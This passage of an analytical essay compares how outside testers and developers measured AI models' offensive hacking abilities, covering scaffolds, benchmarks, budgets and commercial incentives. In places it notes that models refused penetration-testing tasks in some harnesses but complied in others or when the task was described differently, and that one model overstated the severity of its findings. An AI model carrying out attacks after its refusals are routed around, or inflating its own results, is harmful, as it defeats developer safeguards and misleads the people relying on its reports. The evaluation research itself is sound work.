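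The scoring could also explain some of the difference. De Moor and Ziegler found that GPT-5 discovered vulnerabilities more consistently than the earlier engine, and OpenAI's pass@12 metric barely reflects gains in consistency.

### Missing details and commercial interest

XBOW has not published the tasks in its internal benchmark. De Moor and Ziegler do not state how many tasks there were, how often each agent tried them, how uncertain the percentages are, or how many live targets there were. In July XBOW shared data from its experiments with combined models, but it did not do the same for GPT-5 in the August post. XBOW's chart indicates that GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, but the post does not give the earlier models' setting or how much each engine cost to run.

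The strength of these results depends heavily on sample size. If the benchmark had 100 tasks and each agent tried them once, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gain would run from 11 to 37 points. With 30 tasks, it would run from 1 to 47. In the live run, 190 breached targets against 100 would put the true ratio between about 1.5 and 2.4, whereas 19 against 10 would be compatible with no improvement. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) averages three trials over XBOW's 104 public challenges and reports variation of 2–3%. A 24-point rise is far larger, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it unless XBOW's benchmark is very small.

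In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports state what claim a test was designed to examine and share the evidence that its result is valid. XBOW's test was well suited to choosing a model for its product, but XBOW used the result in its post to support a broader claim, that the platform had brought out abilities in GPT-5 that OpenAI's tests had missed.

XBOW had a financial interest in that claim because it sells the platform. It had closed a $75 million funding round in June 2025, two months before the post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M* (2026). In March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced another $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion. DFJ Growth, one of that round's two lead investors, also lists OpenAI among its investments, and by April XBOW (2026) was describing itself as an OpenAI partner. There is no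 sign that either relationship existed when de Moor and Ziegler wrote about GPT-5.

According to the essay on start-up announcements, XBOW has overstated its results before. In 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, which was ranked by reputation rather than earnings. Reputation reflects the number of reports submitted and how many of them clients accept. The essay also notes that a person was involved in every report, as XBOW had disclosed. These criticisms do not concern the GPT-5 test, but they are a reason to look closely at what XBOW's headline figures count.

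XBOW's commercial interest is more likely to have biased its explanation than its measurements. XBOW can use any developer's model, so it has little to gain from overstating GPT-5's abilities, and choosing the wrong model would harm its own product. It has much more to gain from persuading customers that a model needs a platform like its own, and it did not test that claim.

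## Other published comparisons between outside testers and developers

In several cases, including XBOW's test of GPT-5, a second tester reported more ability than the first had found. Two of these cases date from 2024. More comparisons followed in 2026, by which time the developers were reporting strong results of their own. The difference between two testers' scores shows how much the first tester missed only if both used the same model, tasks and safeguards, and the same limits on attempts, steps and computing time.

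### Project Naptime, 2024

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In two of its categories, the model sees the code of a small program and must supply an input that makes the program misbehave. None of the models did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard because models had to answer without writing out their reasoning or trying anything out. Their system, Naptime, let the model reason at length, run the program, examine what happened and check its answer, in up to 16 steps per attempt. They reported that the top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows (inputs too long for the memory set aside for them) and from 24% to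 76% on "advanced memory corruption".

This was a dispute between two outsiders, Meta and Google, because OpenAI developed GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind both of Naptime's top scores. The first pair of figures comes from two tests of GPT-4 Turbo. The second pair apparently compares different models, because Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo on memory corruption was 16%, and the 24% seems to be the score of a model that Google did not rerun.

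The number of attempts also differed, since Meta scored a single reply and Google's top scores allowed up to 20 attempts. To separate the two effects, Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times. They found that many of the memory-corruption programs had an unintended and much easier solution, so they removed it and reran those tests.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score in Google's runs | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
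|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools and the space to reason. Meta's prompt earned only partial credit on these tasks, even over 20 attempts. On the corrected memory-corruption tests, Naptime hardly improved results on a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with it (22%) than without it (27%). Naptime's advantage there appeared only over many attempts. The correction also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 76% to 55%.

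Naptime helped a weaker model much less, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the buffer overflows only from 19% to 21% across 20 attempts. XBOW's explanation of its GPT-5 result also requires a scaffold to add more to a stronger model. But part of the weaker models' trouble came from the instructions, which had not mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence about it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

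### Palisade Research and InterCode-CTF, 2024

The second case does compare an outside tester with a developer. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 high-school-level challenges from the InterCode-CTF collection. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, then solved 81 of 85 challenges from the same collection using common prompting methods and ordinary tools (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

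Turtayev and colleagues, however, used OpenAI models instead of Gemini. GPT-4o chose the actions and o1-preview did the planning, with five attempts at each challenge, so the result cannot show what Gemini 1.0 would have achieved with better software. They also suspected that some of the challenges were in the GPT models' training data, which might partly explain why those models started from a higher level than Gemini. When they told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though most of those may have been easy to guess.

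Palisade's own runs are better evidence because they cover one model under several conditions. With the collection's original scaffold and a single attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges, or 31%, close to the 30% DeepMind reported for Gemini 1.0. With ten attempts, it solved 43. In Palisade's best scaffold, with five attempts, more turns and GPT-4o doing its own planning, it solved 79. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview as the planner added only two more.

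GPT-4o's first score was therefore a poor guide to what the model could do, and the same may have been true of Gemini 1.0. But the early tests in both 2024 cases were very limited. OpenAI's test of GPT-5 already included much of what Google and Palisade had added, such as tools and repeated attempts, so gains as large as theirs would be surprising.

### GPT-5.5, April 2026

XBOW also reported results when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and this time they pointed in the same direction as OpenAI's own. On XBOW's benchmark of vulnerable web applications, Ziegler reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. Ziegler declared the version of the benchmark that included source code dead because GPT-5.5 passed so many of its tasks.

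He did not say how many tasks there were. If there were 100, each tried once, the 30-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would be far too large to attribute to chance, but the 8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 might be due to chance. In June, Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that XBOW had added GPT-5.5 to its product, and cited 75% fewer misses than GPT-5 and 44% fewer than Opus 4.6. These percentages restate the April figures, so they add no new evidence.

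OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the ceiling of the company's CTF test and passed 14 of 15 cyber-range scenarios, against 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI also tried harder to elicit the model's abilities than it had with GPT-5. For a test called VulnLMP, it connected GPT-5.5 to a research harness that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and targeted widely used software such as browsers. The model found credible weaknesses but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was below Critical, the level above High.

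The two accounts differ most on web applications. CVE-Bench is the OpenAI test most like XBOW's benchmark, since both use known vulnerabilities in web applications and OpenAI also withheld the source code. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 only slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, but Ziegler described the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as several times the usual gain between minor versions. OpenAI ran only 34 tasks, which its experts considered relatively straightforward, so there may have been little room for newer models to score higher. XBOW's platform may also have drawn out abilities that OpenAI's harness did not. As with GPT-5, nobody has published a comparison of the two systems on the same tasks.

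OpenAI's card also includes findings from three other outside testers, which mostly agree with OpenAI's own. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) found that average success on its long scenarios rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), received a version of the model that refused less. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% over five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had not managed. In CAISI's evaluation, the model beat its predecessors on formal tests, but experts who probed it by hand saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

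### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic made the strongest claims about Claude Mythos Preview, and outside testers qualified them. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations. That day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on the Firefox browser's code, it produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

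Anthropic got these results with a simple scaffold, consisting of its general coding agent, a brief instruction and a final check by another copy of the model. Its test showed a large jump in ability without anything like a commercial penetration-testing platform. However, Anthropic gave the model the source code for most of this work and could afford thousands of runs.

XBOW tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation and published its findings in May. Ziegler reported that Mythos Preview had 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6 on the web benchmark, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. Opus 4.6 had missed 18% in April. If the benchmark was the same, Mythos Preview missed about 10% without source code, similar to GPT-5.5.

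Anthropic reported a gain of similar size in its system card. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, which means 48% fewer failures. Anthropic later revised the Opus score to 74%, which lowers the reduction in failures to 35%. The tasks and scaffolds were different, so the comparison is rough, but XBOW did not find a much bigger advance than Anthropic had already reported.

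XBOW also found weaknesses in Mythos Preview. The model judged correctly whether a command was safe to run on a client's system in 77.8% of borderline cases, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Its errors often came from following a rule literally and missing the intention. It sometimes rejected real vulnerabilities when the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. It was also expensive, and another model given more time could find more vulnerabilities for the same estimated running cost.

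Ziegler thought the model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The difference may be partly because Anthropic sent its reviewers only the findings it had already ranked as most severe. Web faults may also be harder to rate than the memory errors that made up most of Anthropic's sample.

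Another experiment bears on how far Anthropic's source-code results apply to penetration testing. Every vulnerability in XBOW's benchmark is visible in the code, yet Mythos Preview's performance fell more when it lost access to the running website than when it lost access to the code. This suggests that a model's skill at auditing source code only partly predicts its performance against live systems. XBOW has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its product specialises in live systems, but Ziegler's comparison does provide evidence for it.

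### Two versions under one name

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different models. The outside tests in Anthropic's system card used an early snapshot. That snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, but it failed on a second test range that imitated industrial equipment. Anthropic called these results a lower bound because performance was still rising when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

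The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI found that this version completed its industrial range in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The published pre-release results clearly understated what Anthropic released, and the newer version is a more likely cause than poor elicitation.

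Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The released version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, so Epoch AI considers Anthropic's claim well supported in that area. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that models' ability to develop exploits had worried them more than their ability to find vulnerabilities.

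The practical gain in finding vulnerabilities was harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to 100 million dollars in credits to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

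This appears to contradict Ziegler, who thought Mythos Preview was best at finding possible vulnerabilities in source code and less impressive at confirming them. The difference is partly because XBOW and Epoch AI's index cover different software. XBOW tests web applications and counts only validated exploits, so its miss rate reflects both finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Several of Epoch AI's most influential benchmarks concern browsers and operating systems, where building an exploit is often the harder part. Epoch AI's index also isn't fully independent of the other evidence, because it includes scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and XBOW. Epoch AI could not confirm any details of XBOW's benchmark beyond what XBOW had published.

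None of the four main pairs of tests meets all four conditions for a direct comparison.

| Comparison | Same model? | Same tasks? | Same budget? | Same safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta, CyberSecEval 2 | Yes for buffer overflows, apparently not for the 24% figure | Yes, with some corrections by Google | No, but Google reran Meta's prompt with equal attempts | Not stated |
| Palisade and Google DeepMind, InterCode-CTF | No | Nearly | Unclear | Not stated |
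| XBOW and OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes in name; XBOW had early access | No | No | Not stated |
| XBOW and Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Yes in name; several versions existed | No | No | Unclear, though Anthropic's filters did not block approved users |

### The Cyber Weapon Index

In *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen deliberately tested models without a scaffold. It gave 18 American and Chinese models control of a computer and let them issue commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other supporting software. A model's score on the firm's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores out of 100, one for how well it finds vulnerabilities in compiled programs and one for how far it gets in an intrusion into a test network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49.

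Booz Allen then argued that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Its main evidence was that Claude Sonnet, paired with an attack harness, "rivaled" Mythos. Claude Sonnet 5 had ranked 15th, with a score of 13. This would mean the harness greatly improved the results of an unchanged model, but Booz Allen did not report the combination's score, the number of runs or the budget.

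In *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, The Next Web said software had closed a 67-point gap, which goes further than the evidence. Booz Allen discusses the harness in connection with intrusions, and Sonnet 5 had scored 27 on intrusions and zero on finding vulnerabilities. If the harness had raised its intrusion score to Mythos's 86 and changed nothing else, its overall score would have been 43, still far below 80.

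Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Booz Allen observed that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when it has specialised tools or a different description of the task, so some of Sonnet's improvement could have come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Refusals affect the ranking too. The October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covers 30 models and marks those that refused to attack without special permission from their developer. A low intrusion score for one of those models is weak evidence of low ability.

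The firm's broader complaint, that developers' reports measure only the model on its own, was also out of date by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published tests in which a model worked with tools and other agents for long periods. Booz Allen also had a commercial interest, since it launched the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attackers (Booz Allen, 2026).

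Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, liked the test's simplicity but thought it could be too alarming. Sanabria noted that Booz Allen had left out what the attacks cost, and that even a five-figure sum might put off criminals who have easier ways to make money. Sanabria also assumed that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and mentions intrusion-detection sensors, but it describes the sensors as a way of verifying what the models did and does not say that anything tried to stop the models. Testing a bare model may understate what a full system would do on the test network, and results from that network may still overstate how easily the full system would succeed elsewhere.

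The first ranking did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had just said the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. Booz Allen added it within a week, and it became the second model to take over the network reliably. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on the company's long scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, although most of its medium and hard challenges on real software and hardware remained unsolved. A year after GPT-5, OpenAI had made the stronger claim first, and the outside tests broadly supported a sharp rise in ability but did not settle whether the model had reached the Critical threshold.

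## How much the scaffold adds when the model stays the same

XBOW has not published a test that changes only the scaffold around GPT-5, but several studies since late 2025 have come close to such a test for other systems. The most direct, *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary of Kroda Labs, July 2026), compared two specialised penetration-testing systems with plain coding agents.

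A plain coding agent is a general programming assistant that writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again. It has no security-specific components. Attacking a web application often means writing short programs that send requests and examine the replies, so a plain agent is a much harder baseline to beat than a chatbot.

### XBOW's public challenges

Dhakal and colleagues used XBOW's 104 public web challenges. XBOW's pass rate rose from 55% to 79% with GPT-5 on a separate, private benchmark. According to *Mako* (2026), a paper about another web-hacking agent, 45 of the public challenges are labelled easy, 51 medium and 8 hard.

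XBOW gave the firms that wrote the challenges a list of vulnerability types to cover and let them design the challenges themselves (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*). It then gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The most senior solved 85%, the next most senior 59%, and all five together 87.5%. XBOW's platform matched the most senior tester's score in 28 minutes.

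*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) notes that Waisman asked developers not to train on the challenges and that XBOW withheld its official solutions, both to limit leaks into training data. Dhakal and colleagues also planted a new random flag before every run so that a model could not succeed by recalling an old one, although it could still recognise how a challenge works.

### Choosing the plain agent

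Dhakal and colleagues first ran three plain coding agents twice each on the full set. All three used GPT-5 with the same reasoning setting and a limit of $0.75 per challenge.

| Plain agent with GPT-5 | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 67.3%, compared with 53.4% for OpenCode and 50.0% for Pi. The choice of scaffold therefore changed the average by up to 17 points before anyone added a security component. The gap arose partly because OpenCode and Pi stopped earlier on many of the challenges they failed. Codex may also suit GPT-5 better because OpenAI develops both.

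This spread also matters for OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, because the company described its harness only briefly. The "simple harness" could be as good as Codex or much weaker.

### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues chose Codex as the baseline because it scored highest. They then defined the architecture residual as

Δ = P − C

where P is the published score of a specialised system and C is the plain agent's average score on a single pass, using the closest available model.

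*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) introduces MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents and tests each exploit before accepting it. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* presents PentestGPT V2, which adds its own planning, memory and search components.

| Specialised system | Model | Published score | Plain Codex, average pass | Residual | Plain Codex, either of two passes |
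|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

MAPTA solved 80 challenges and plain Codex averaged 70, a residual of ten challenges. The residual for PentestGPT V2 is about five. Dhakal and colleagues interpret a residual of up to 5 points as little visible benefit, 5 to 15 as a sign that the architecture may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage. PentestGPT V2 only just reaches the 5-to-15 range.

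Both residuals depend on the choice of baseline. MAPTA's would have been about 24 points against OpenCode or about 27 against Pi, enough to count as substantial. A company could make its platform look good by comparing it with a weak plain agent.

Chance also affects the scores. Codex solved 70 challenges on both passes with GPT-5, but 22 changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. If each challenge has a fixed probability p of success, the expected number of changes between two passes is the sum of 2p(1 − p) over all challenges, which is twice the variance of the total for one pass. Twenty-two changes therefore give a rough estimate of 11 for the variance, or a standard deviation of about 3.3 challenges.

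If MAPTA's score comes from one run with similar noise, its ten-challenge lead is about 2.5 standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. By the same calculation, PentestGPT V2's lead is borderline, at about two standard errors, assuming its score averages three runs.

A second pass by the plain agent closed both gaps, but this comparison favours the plain agent because it had two chances at each challenge. Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 cost about $55 and a single pass cost $28, while MAPTA's published run cost $21. MAPTA's architecture therefore seems to have both saved money and solved more challenges on the first try.

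The study's largest weakness is that Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either specialised system. They took the scores from the original papers, whose experiments had different budgets and reasoning settings. About 40 of the 104 challenges also needed repairs before they would run, so the systems may not have faced exactly the same targets. These differences could make a residual too large or too small, and the estimate of chance above doesn't account for them.

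### Changing the model or the instructions

The researchers also kept Codex and changed the model.

| Model in plain Codex | First pass | Second pass | Average | Cost limit per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | $5.00 |

Each new model added 12.5 points, more than either architecture residual. The rising cost limit explains only part of these gains. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less each, compared with GPT-5's 70 in one pass or 81 in two. GPT-5.5 also processed fewer tokens than GPT-5, so its higher costs mostly reflect a higher price per token. However, GPT-5.5 is the newest of the three models, so it was the most likely to have learned about the public challenges in training.

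Comparing whole systems can easily give the scaffold too much credit. PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.2 scores 17.7 points more than plain Codex with GPT-5. Of that difference, 12.5 points come from the newer model (79.8 − 67.3) and 5.2 from everything else (85.0 − 79.8).

Dhakal and colleagues tried two sets of security-specific instructions with GPT-5. Codex's average fell from 67.3% to 58.7% with one and 61.5% with the other, and the cost per pass rose. By the same noise estimate, the larger fall is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller one might be. Other instructions might still help, but these results show that telling a model more about security does not always improve its score.

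XBOW's own score on these challenges suggests a larger effect for its platform. XBOW reported 85% in 2024 with the models available then, while plain Codex with the newer GPT-5 averaged almost 18 points less. If GPT-5 is better at this work, the gap would be wider with matched models. However, XBOW published the score itself, without stating in its post how many attempts or how much computing the platform used. Waisman wrote that the company wanted the challenges as a baseline for "measurement and improvement". If XBOW improved its platform by testing it on these challenges, the platform may have had an advantage on them that would not carry over to new targets.

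### Different scaffolds on a live network

All the results above come from small applications built to be broken into. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. The test compared ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent delegates work to other agents and a separate component checks the findings.

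The university had authorised the test. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to spend at least ten hours on it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only what it found in the first ten. They scored each valid finding by adding its technical complexity to a severity weight, which ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical vulnerability. They designed the formula to give more credit for difficult exploits than an ordinary penetration test would.

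Five of the scaffolds used GPT-5, which makes this one of the few comparisons of scaffolds with the same model on real systems.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, a research agent | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| MAPTA | none | – | – | – |
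| Incalmo, a network-attack agent | none | – | – | – |

With all three running GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 38% more than Codex and nearly three times as much as CyAgent. ARTEMIS outscored five of the ten professionals, Codex outscored two, and CyAgent outscored none. Most of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from the complexity score. The two were close on severity, so Codex would have scored almost as high under a formula based mainly on the damage an attacker could do.

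The scaffolds also differed in how long they kept the model working. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. A scaffold can contribute persistence, so the comparison is still a fair test of complete systems, but it can't show whether ARTEMIS achieved more per hour.

MAPTA, which had beaten plain Codex on the public challenges, found nothing on the university network because GPT-5 refused the task, so this result doesn't measure MAPTA's skill. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ARTEMIS used both models without a refusal.

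The study's best-known result, that ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals, comes from a different configuration, which scored 95.2 with a mixture of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models. The 42-point difference between the two ARTEMIS versions is much larger than the 15-point difference between ARTEMIS and Codex with GPT-5, so here too the choice of model mattered a great deal. In CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 4 points more than GPT-5. This is consistent with the choice of model mattering more in some scaffolds than in others, although the ARTEMIS mixture included several models besides Sonnet 4.

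Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once and acknowledged that their samples were too small for proper statistical tests. One more critical finding would have added at least 8 points for severity alone, more than half of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex. The university's security staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would normally have blocked.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on standard puzzles. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, and it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. The gap is consistent with one challenge out of 37, and they attributed it to chance. They had not expected a large gain, because they designed ARTEMIS to help with long-term planning, not to add security knowledge. When they gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed, it found each one at least once. Its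 difficulty had been noticing where to look, which a short puzzle with one planted flaw hardly tests.

This is relevant to OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5, half of which was based on CTF challenges. If other scaffolds behave like ARTEMIS, a developer could add a sophisticated scaffold, see no improvement on its CTF challenges, and wrongly conclude that scaffolding would make little difference on a real network.

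### Thirteen specialised frameworks and two plain agents

One specialised system beating one plain agent is weak evidence that specialised systems do better in general. In April 2026, Peng and colleagues published a broader comparison of 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks and two plain coding agents. They ran every system with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, on 22 of XBOW's public challenges. Each system tried every challenge twice and earned 2 points for each success on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130.

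| System, all with the same model | Points out of 130 |
|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER, the best specialised framework | 88 |
| Second to fourth specialised frameworks | 83, 77, 77 |
| Plain agent, Kimi CLI | 72 |
| Plain agent, Claude Code | 69 |
| Fifth to twelfth specialised frameworks | 68 down to 27 |
| PentestGPT, the last | 18 |

Both plain agents, which had a terminal with security tools and short instructions, beat nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. The best framework beat the better plain agent by 16 points, or 12% of the maximum. This gap is similar in size to MAPTA's residual, but it probably overstates the benefit of specialisation, because the best of 13 noisy scores is likely to have been raised by luck. The version of PentestGPT that came last is a modified form of an older system, not PentestGPT V2.

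The same model scored anywhere from 18 to 88 points depending on its scaffold. Most of that range lies below the plain agents' scores, and many of the specialised frameworks made the model perform worse. Peng and colleagues reviewed the run records and attributed much of this to lost information, conflicting advice between agents and restrictions on how the model could act. In a separate experiment, four of six frameworks scored higher without their libraries of security knowledge.

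Two of the frameworks allow a closer comparison because they are built on coding agents that also served as baselines. XBow-Comp, an open-source project and not XBOW's product, uses Kimi CLI and scored 77, against 72 for Kimi CLI alone. The five points equal one more success on a hard challenge. Tinyctfer uses Claude Code and scored 68, against 69 for Claude Code alone. The security additions had no clear effect on the total score in either case.

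Peng and colleagues selected the 22 challenges themselves and ran each system only twice, so small differences in rank mean little. Their results show that a specialised design does not guarantee a better score. But the frameworks were free research and competition software, so we can't infer how a well-funded commercial platform would have done.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

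Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold. Happe and Cito report that penetration-testing researchers gradually replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models became more capable. The drop in the architecture residual from 9.6 points with GPT-5 to 5.2 with GPT-5.2 seems consistent with this.

However, a better model also leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. MAPTA's failure rate was 29% lower than plain Codex's (23.1% against 32.7%), and PentestGPT V2's was 26% lower (15.0% against 20.2%), so by this measure the benefit hardly changed. These comparisons also involve different scaffolds, so they cannot show how any one scaffold's value changes from model to model. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex already averages 92.3%, which leaves at most 7.7 points for any scaffold to add, so the public challenges are now too easy to measure that change.

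Peng and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they ran two of their frameworks with five models each.

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |

Opus 4.6 scored highest in both frameworks and had the smallest difference between them, but the other models' results do not show that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. Gemini scored higher in the framework where the others scored lower. GPT-5.2 came last in both, although it solved about 80% of the full set in Codex. One reason was that XBow-Comp ends the task at any turn without a tool call, so GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds. A low score of this kind reflects a poor match between model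 and scaffold and is weak evidence about either one alone.

The most systematic evidence comes from outside security. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. He had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault interrupted some of the Anthropic models' runs, so the results depend on whether those runs count as failures.

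| Model | Level 1 (easier), faulty runs excluded | Level 2 (harder), faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

After Starace excluded the faulty runs, the three Anthropic models matched his prediction on the easier questions. Haiku, the least capable, depended most on its scaffold, and Opus, the most capable, depended least. This pattern disappeared on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap in the study, from 56% to 84% depending on the scaffold. A statistical test across both difficulty levels confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but in the opposite direction from the one he had predicted.

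The 28-point gap may overstate the scaffold's effect. It falls to 14 points if the faulty runs are counted as failures. Opus's worst scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which shared the same set. In the statistical model, those two gave Opus almost the same advantage over the worst one, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes a model plan first might help less when the model already reasons at length.

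On coding tasks, by contrast, Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that changing the scaffold shifted a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Developers train models heavily for programming, so general coding scaffolds may already be close to what those models need. That might also explain why plain coding agents do so well on XBOW's public challenges, where much of the work is programming.

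GAIA provides a counterexample to the assumption that the elicitation gap must close as models improve, but its tasks involve no hacking, so its results don't show how much a penetration-testing platform adds. The penetration-testing studies do measure hacking, but none of them tests the same specialised scaffold and the same plain agent across several generations of models on tasks that remain difficult. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT on three practice machines. The older system, running the openly available model Kimi K2.5, completed one, and the newer system, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed all three. But the model and the scaffold changed together, so Lovelace and colleagues declined to say which had caused the improvement.

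## How attempts, budgets and choice of tasks move the score

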